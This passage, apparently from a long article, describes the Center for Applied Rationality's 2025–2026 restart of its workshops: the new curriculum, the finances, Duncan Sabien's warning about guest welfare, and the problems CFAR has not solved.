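Salamon had read such objections and replied to some of them at the time, so the match is not independent confirmation. She also had no new measurements, and nobody has counted how many people went through something like Bob's experience or compared the techniques CFAR kept with those it dropped. But she was admitting faults she had good reason to overlook, and she knew the workshops from the inside, which the lawyer mostly did not.

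They also differ about the cause. The lawyer blamed the loss of neutrality and wanted CFAR to divide its effort between AI researchers and the public. Salamon traces her mistakes to habits that began while CFAR was still officially neutral, well before December 2016. A neutral school can also please its students without helping them. The lawyer's plan would still have done some good, because people working on ordinary projects would have found out sooner when a technique failed.

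Salamon's conclusions count most against the defender who had argued in 2016 that a shared commitment to AI safety would help people coordinate. By 2022 she thought this kind of agreement was part of what had gone wrong, because people busy showing their commitment were less likely to say that the plan made no sense to them.

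## The restart without recruiting, 2025 and 2026

Salamon had given up recruiting and had to find out whether the workshops were worth running without it. CFAR began in June 2025 with a small experiment, a course of about three days at Arbor Summer Camp in Berkeley, and told former guests "We're not dead!" In September it announced two full workshops, one in California from 5 to 9 November and one near Austin, Texas, from 21 to 25 January 2026. Salamon called them pilots because she wanted to be free to stop if the old problems proved too hard.

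CFAR ran both workshops. In June 2026, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene announced a third in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, planned for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area.

CFAR also asked people to call it "a Center for Applied Rationality", so that it wouldn't seem like the one official home of the subject. Readers objected that this sounded like nonsense in conversation and made people wonder whether there were other centers with the same name. CFAR then asked people to use "a" only when it was easy.

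### Who teaches, and what

All of CFAR's instructors now work very part-time. Yudkowsky had recommended this in 2009, when he advised people to teach rationality on Sundays, and Salamon admits in CFAR's September announcement that she had not believed him. She thinks part-time work is healthier for the instructors. It should also make them more willing to ask whether CFAR ought to close, since they no longer depend on it for income or a sense of purpose.

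The workshops had grown to 40 guests by the end of the earlier period, but CFAR has gone back to 25, with about eight in most classes. It still teaches almost all its well-known techniques. The main exception is internal double crux, which it dropped from mainline workshops shortly before the pause in 2020.

Much of the new third of the course is about what CFAR calls "who-ness". CFAR doesn't define the term precisely, but offers "pride", "ego", "spark" and "authorship" as alternatives. The idea is that describing people as bundles of beliefs and goals leaves out where they get the energy to do things. For example, people often work harder after somebody notices a detail they took trouble over. Another example is a game of Go that a phone call ends midway. By then, a player has linked hopes, fears and questions, such as whether an earlier move was necessary, and never finds out the answers.

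CFAR's rough theory is that small parts of the mind join into something like businesses, each able to do a particular task, and that success and recognition keep them from going bankrupt. The businesses are a metaphor, and CFAR acknowledges that most of its material has never been tested in a randomised trial.

In November one instructor taught a class on pride, and another class drew on Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. A third covered the habit of answering an easier question than the one at hand. Guests noticed which easy questions they were using to judge one another, then talked to those people to check their judgments. They could find out within minutes if they were wrong, which most lessons about bias don't allow.

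The new material also changes what CFAR means by a good technique. Salamon says rationalists traditionally asked whether a technique helped people form more accurate beliefs and whether it helped them reach their stated goals. She keeps the first test, but in place of the second, CFAR now pays attention to what people take pride in and what gives them the energy to act. This might have helped Bob, the burnt-out worker in Salamon's 2022 essay, who had a clear goal but whose tiredness was a reason to doubt it. However, it is easier to check whether people have reached a stated goal than whether they are more aware of what they take pride in.

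On the last full day of the November workshop, guests spent three and a half hours on an exercise called Questing. One person, the "hero", worked on whatever they liked for about ten minutes while a "sidekick" helped as directed, and then they swapped. Guests rated it the best activity, though similar exercises had once left many people feeling hurried or attacked. The rating comes from an exit survey, which has the same weakness that readers pointed out in the 2011 camp's survey.

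### Why another workshop

One reader wondered why CFAR had gone back to the same kind of event. The reader thought that somebody starting afresh would also try weekly courses, individual coaching and experiments with clear measurements.

CFAR replied that a shorter event would end just as guests had settled in, and that a seven-day event would achieve only a little more than one lasting four and a half days. CFAR does offer coaching, but one staff member had spent hours failing to learn Andrew Critch's techniques from him one-to-one, then learned them in an hour by watching him teach a class. Critch went more slowly for the class, and seeing other people adapt the techniques to themselves helped.

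CFAR also said that it aimed to create a certain kind of social setting in which some training takes place, and that this described its work more accurately than "individual rationality training". Sceptics had long suspected that the people taking part mattered more than the classes. CFAR now partly agrees, although it thinks each depends on the other.

An attendee of a 2018 workshop run jointly by CFAR and MIRI later came to believe that people make bad decisions mainly because of emotional blocks. Many other retreats now work on these blocks, so the attendee asked how CFAR differed. Salamon answered that she wanted to combine awareness of feelings with careful reasoning about cause and effect, which she thought such retreats neglected. The attendee also valued both but doubted that people should learn them together, since someone who has hardly ever cried may first need to stop checking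 whether each feeling is justified, and most classes in CFAR's handbook encourage such checking.

A donor thought CFAR was overlooking AI as a tool. The donor wrote that from 2026 onward, better thinking would probably involve people and AI systems working together. The donor had used Anthropic's Claude to work backwards from goals. The donor also noted that such systems are good at rough numerical estimates and that researchers are testing them as mediators in disagreements, but admitted that AI can help people deceive themselves. A course in judgement could reasonably teach people to notice when this happens, whether or not they care about AI risk.

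Another difficulty, which Salamon raised herself, is that people who experiment with their own minds need frequent contact with things that can fail. She noted that at Burning Man, many of them also have to repair complicated electronics in a desert without spare parts. Readers suggested wood-carving, pottery and data puzzles with known answers. Guests now have a session in which they take apart broken objects and try to mend them, which looks like an attempt to meet this need.

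### A purpose other than AI safety

CFAR no longer plans its work backwards from what would be good for AI safety, including recruiting for the field. Salamon writes in the December fundraising post that her motives "do and don't relate to AI safety". One connection is that she wants guests to trust their own judgement and look for results they can see. She hopes this will weaken what she regards as the rationalist community's tendency to help AI companies, but says it is only a hope.

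In September a reader asked whether the workshops had any values of their own that CFAR would not let AI override. Salamon came nearest to answering in December, when she set out a rule that forbids large burdens unless the people who bear them can see what they are getting in return. She says the rule comes closest to expressing what she changed her mind about in 2020.

The rule applies to everything CFAR depends on. Somebody has to understand what keeps each resource going, believe in how CFAR uses it, and see enough of the results to change course. Staff should be no worse off for working there, even in the short run. Guests should try a habit because it makes sense to them, and keep it only if it seems to help. An occasional bad experience is acceptable if CFAR learns from it and does not come to rely on such experiences.

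This rules out the argument, common before 2020, that exhausting work or an uncomfortable technique was worthwhile because it might eventually help with AI. The rule could change, since Salamon said she would review her principles every three months and announce any change, including a change of leader. Outsiders can at least compare what CFAR does with what she wrote.

Salamon, the executive director, thinks the workshops have already become less manipulative. She now tries not to influence anyone unless she makes an equal effort to let them influence her. In November she felt relaxed around the guests. Another instructor, Jack Carroll, told her it was the first workshop where they had liked the participants, having felt "at war" with them before. When a reader found this sad, Carroll explained that they had exaggerated and had always basically liked people. At earlier workshops they had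 felt they were representing CFAR and its skills, which made them put on a mask and hide between classes, whereas now they had nothing to sell. Carroll added that they had also become less socially anxious, so the new approach may not be the only reason for the change.

MIRI now concentrates on the public and governments, and would have little use for the old arrangement. In September 2025, the month CFAR announced its return, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. For that work, MIRI needs writers and people who understand governments more than it needs logicians and Haskell programmers.

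The remaining link is mostly shared history. Salamon came from MIRI, and the classic classes derive from Yudkowsky's Sequences. CFAR also once hoped to help the rationalist and effective altruist communities absorb large numbers of newcomers, but Salamon says that Lightcone, which runs Less Wrong, has mostly taken over that work. A guest may still go home wanting to work on alignment, but CFAR does not run the workshops for that purpose.

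### Paying for it

CFAR lost its best argument for donations from people worried about AI when it gave up recruiting. Salamon has also stopped promoting CFAR on the grounds that workshops make people better effective altruists or that the instructors have special knowledge to teach. She discourages donations from anyone looking for an efficient way to save lives with their money, and prefers donors who have benefited from CFAR or just want it to exist.

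In late December 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, which it expected to last four months. At its planned 2020 spending rate, that would have lasted little more than a month. The table shows how much it expected to need in 2026 beyond its income from workshops and bookings.

| Item | Expected net cost |
|---|---|
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Venue in Bodega Bay | $85,000 |
| Four workshops | $130,600 |
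| Developing classes | $25,000 |
| Total | $312,600 |

The venue costs about $285,000 a year, mainly for the mortgage, upkeep and taxes, and CFAR hoped to earn $200,000 by renting it to other groups. CFAR put the net cost at $20,000 to $50,000, because holding its own events there would save it perhaps $35,000 to $65,000. The table leaves out those savings because they bring in no cash. With $129,000 already in hand, CFAR would be about $184,000 short, close to the $200,000 in donations it said it needed to get comfortably through the year. It set a basic fundraising target of $125,000 and expected some matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

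The November workshop lost about $28,400. If 25 guests attended, each would have had to pay about $1,100 more for CFAR to break even. CFAR says a workshop with 25 guests at full price would make a profit, but the people it most wants include students and others choosing a career, many of whom qualify for the lowest price. Inflation also makes the full price lower than it looks, since $3,900 in 2012 is worth roughly $5,500 now, as Salamon points out.

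She admits CFAR has no proven plan for supporting itself in this way. If donations failed, it could sell the venue and run on the proceeds for a few years. If the new approach could not pay for itself in the end, she would look for other sources of income and then close CFAR rather than go back to the old approach.

CFAR was still operating six months later, in June 2026, when it advertised the autumn workshop. It had planned four mainline workshops for 2026 but had apparently held only one by then, since the announcement mentions only two past workshops, in November 2025 and January 2026.

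### Sabien's warning

The most serious objection to the restart came from Duncan Sabien, the former curriculum director. In the comments on the September announcement, he said he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He had not been involved with CFAR since leaving and could not say what the new workshops would be like, but he knew some of the people running them and did not trust them to look after guests properly. In June 2022 he had written to advise one of them to stay away from any such project, and had received no answer.

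Sabien argued that a workshop puts people in a vulnerable position because they set aside their usual ways of doing things and examine their problems and values, far from home, among instructors with higher status. While working at CFAR, he had assumed that everyone on the staff felt obliged to put guests first, much as doctors and therapists are supposed to. He came to believe that some of them had not even been trying to do so, and that they had other aims, including AI, that might come before a guest's interests.

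He thought this had caused no problem for at least 95 per cent of participants. The rest could still number up to about 95, since roughly 1,900 people have attended the longer programmes. Sabien asked readers to imagine choosing between professionals who always have your interests at heart and professionals who do except when they see a use for you. Most people would want to know which kind they were getting, even if the second kind treated nearly everyone well.

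One reader asked Sabien for details, saying that without them nobody could judge whether the behaviour was irresponsible, and CFAR could never clear its name. Sabien replied that he was being as specific as he could and wished he were free to say more. That may well be true, but outsiders still have to decide how much to trust him.

Salamon denied that she and her colleagues had ever neglected this duty, and said the workshops had probably been worth running throughout. She granted that some guests had probably suffered "subtle damage to parts of their skills and outlook and aesthetics" that was hard for them or CFAR to notice, and she expected some of this to continue.

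She hoped to make it rarer by respecting guests more deeply and drawing on several schools of thought. She would also treat guests as fellow hobbyists with ideas of their own and stop behaving as if AI were an emergency. She warned that CFAR could not vet everyone, so guests should not assume that all its alumni are trustworthy.

Salamon and Sabien agree that most guests did well and that some came to harm. They disagree about whether staff knowingly put other aims first, and neither has offered evidence that outsiders could check. Sabien added that he would give little weight to assurances from people who had failed before, because he had seen them solve one problem and then create a similar one.

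CFAR has one less reason to make use of guests now that it has stopped recruiting, but it still needs volunteers, donors and people to try out new classes. The good atmosphere in November is weak evidence that the problem has gone. Even if 5 per cent of guests were still at risk, a group of 25 would have a 28 per cent chance of including none of them, and anyone affected might not realise it by the last day.

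Readers were divided. Sabien noted that one of his comments had 18 votes and a total score of minus two. If all votes counted equally, that would mean eight readers agreed with him and ten disagreed, but Less Wrong gives some members' votes more weight. He also argued that people who had been treated well could not show that everyone had been.

Other former staff were glad to see CFAR return, and two former instructors, Lauren Lee and Adam Scholl, supported it publicly. Another, Leah, had taught at CFAR for a year and used to describe the job as teaching "defensive driving for your brain". She remembered that some colleagues, unlike her, were there mainly to reduce existential risk. When she asked how well her description fitted the new CFAR, Salamon rated the fit at about five out of ten.

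According to Salamon, a sizable majority of the people she heard from were enthusiastic, while some old friends and colleagues quietly doubted that the restart was a good idea. People who missed having the workshops probably had more reason to write to her than others did. In her appeal for donations, she mentioned the doubts, and Sabien by name, because she wanted to show that CFAR could now carry on without hiding such criticism.

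### Problems CFAR has not solved

CFAR published a list of its remaining problems along with the fundraiser. One was that its old techniques seemed good for quick insights but may have made it harder, or at least no easier, to do slower things such as exercise, work steadily at an ordinary job or learn from textbooks over a long period. The head of another mathematics programme for young people had complained that SPARC, the summer camp connected with CFAR, or Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction seemed to leave students less interested in gradual study and more interested in immediate cleverness.

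Two readers disagreed about exercise, saying CFAR's techniques had helped them do more of it. The complaint about textbooks is more troubling, because people become mathematicians largely through years of slow study. If CFAR weakened people's taste for such study, the training may have damaged one of the abilities MIRI most needed. The evidence is an anecdote that CFAR heard years earlier and says it may not remember correctly.

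CFAR also admits that it does not know how the workshops work. Guests seem to start noticing things about their lives, for example that they hate ironing and could pay somebody else to do it. Neither they nor the staff can easily explain the change afterwards, so CFAR cannot tell whether the rationality exercises cause it or whether something harmful comes with the benefits.

CFAR thinks its workshops are more than enjoyable parties, because it has seen alumni use skills they did not arrive with. It gives the example of a lawnmower that breaks on a public holiday, when the shops are shut. Most people, it says, decide that they cannot mow the lawn. Its alumni may also decide not to bother, but they usually realise that they could ring a gardener and offer to rent a mower. Two instructors used to discuss such cases, sometimes months or years after a workshop, but they knew who had attended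 and would have been looking for signs of success.

*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, posted on 16 February 2026, is a short, concrete account that a guest wrote after finding surprisingly little online about what happens at a workshop. It gives the usual case for going, which is that CFAR teaches mental tools for forming accurate beliefs, and that accurate beliefs help people achieve their goals. CFAR encourages guests to publish such accounts and sometimes offers scholarships to those who do, so readers will want to know whether the writer received one.

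A volunteer from rural Spain took part in CFAR's online test sessions, where staff try out unfinished classes. The volunteer admired the group but found much of it confusing, and recognised most of the terms but hadn't absorbed what they meant. They were unsure how to behave, and the closest comparison they could think of was talking therapy, which is unusual where they live. CFAR says the test sessions give a poor idea of what a workshop is like.

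The most serious item on the list is that CFAR may have made some alumni more vulnerable to cults. Guests who get used to doing strange things with their minds on an instructor's recommendation, hoping for some distant benefit to the world, may later do the same for someone worse. CFAR says it knows this from experience. It also suspects that it taught the wider rationalist community to see using techniques to alter one's own mind as normal and healthy, with too little warning about when it isn't.

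CFAR now tells guests that they are responsible for their own choices and should check whether a habit helps them. It also wants them to spend more time making things and learning about the world, and less time examining themselves. One reader thought the danger came from desperation to fix something, which makes exotic offers of power more attractive. CFAR agreed, but was puzzled that Yudkowsky, who has plenty of that urgency, resists such offers better than most people without it.
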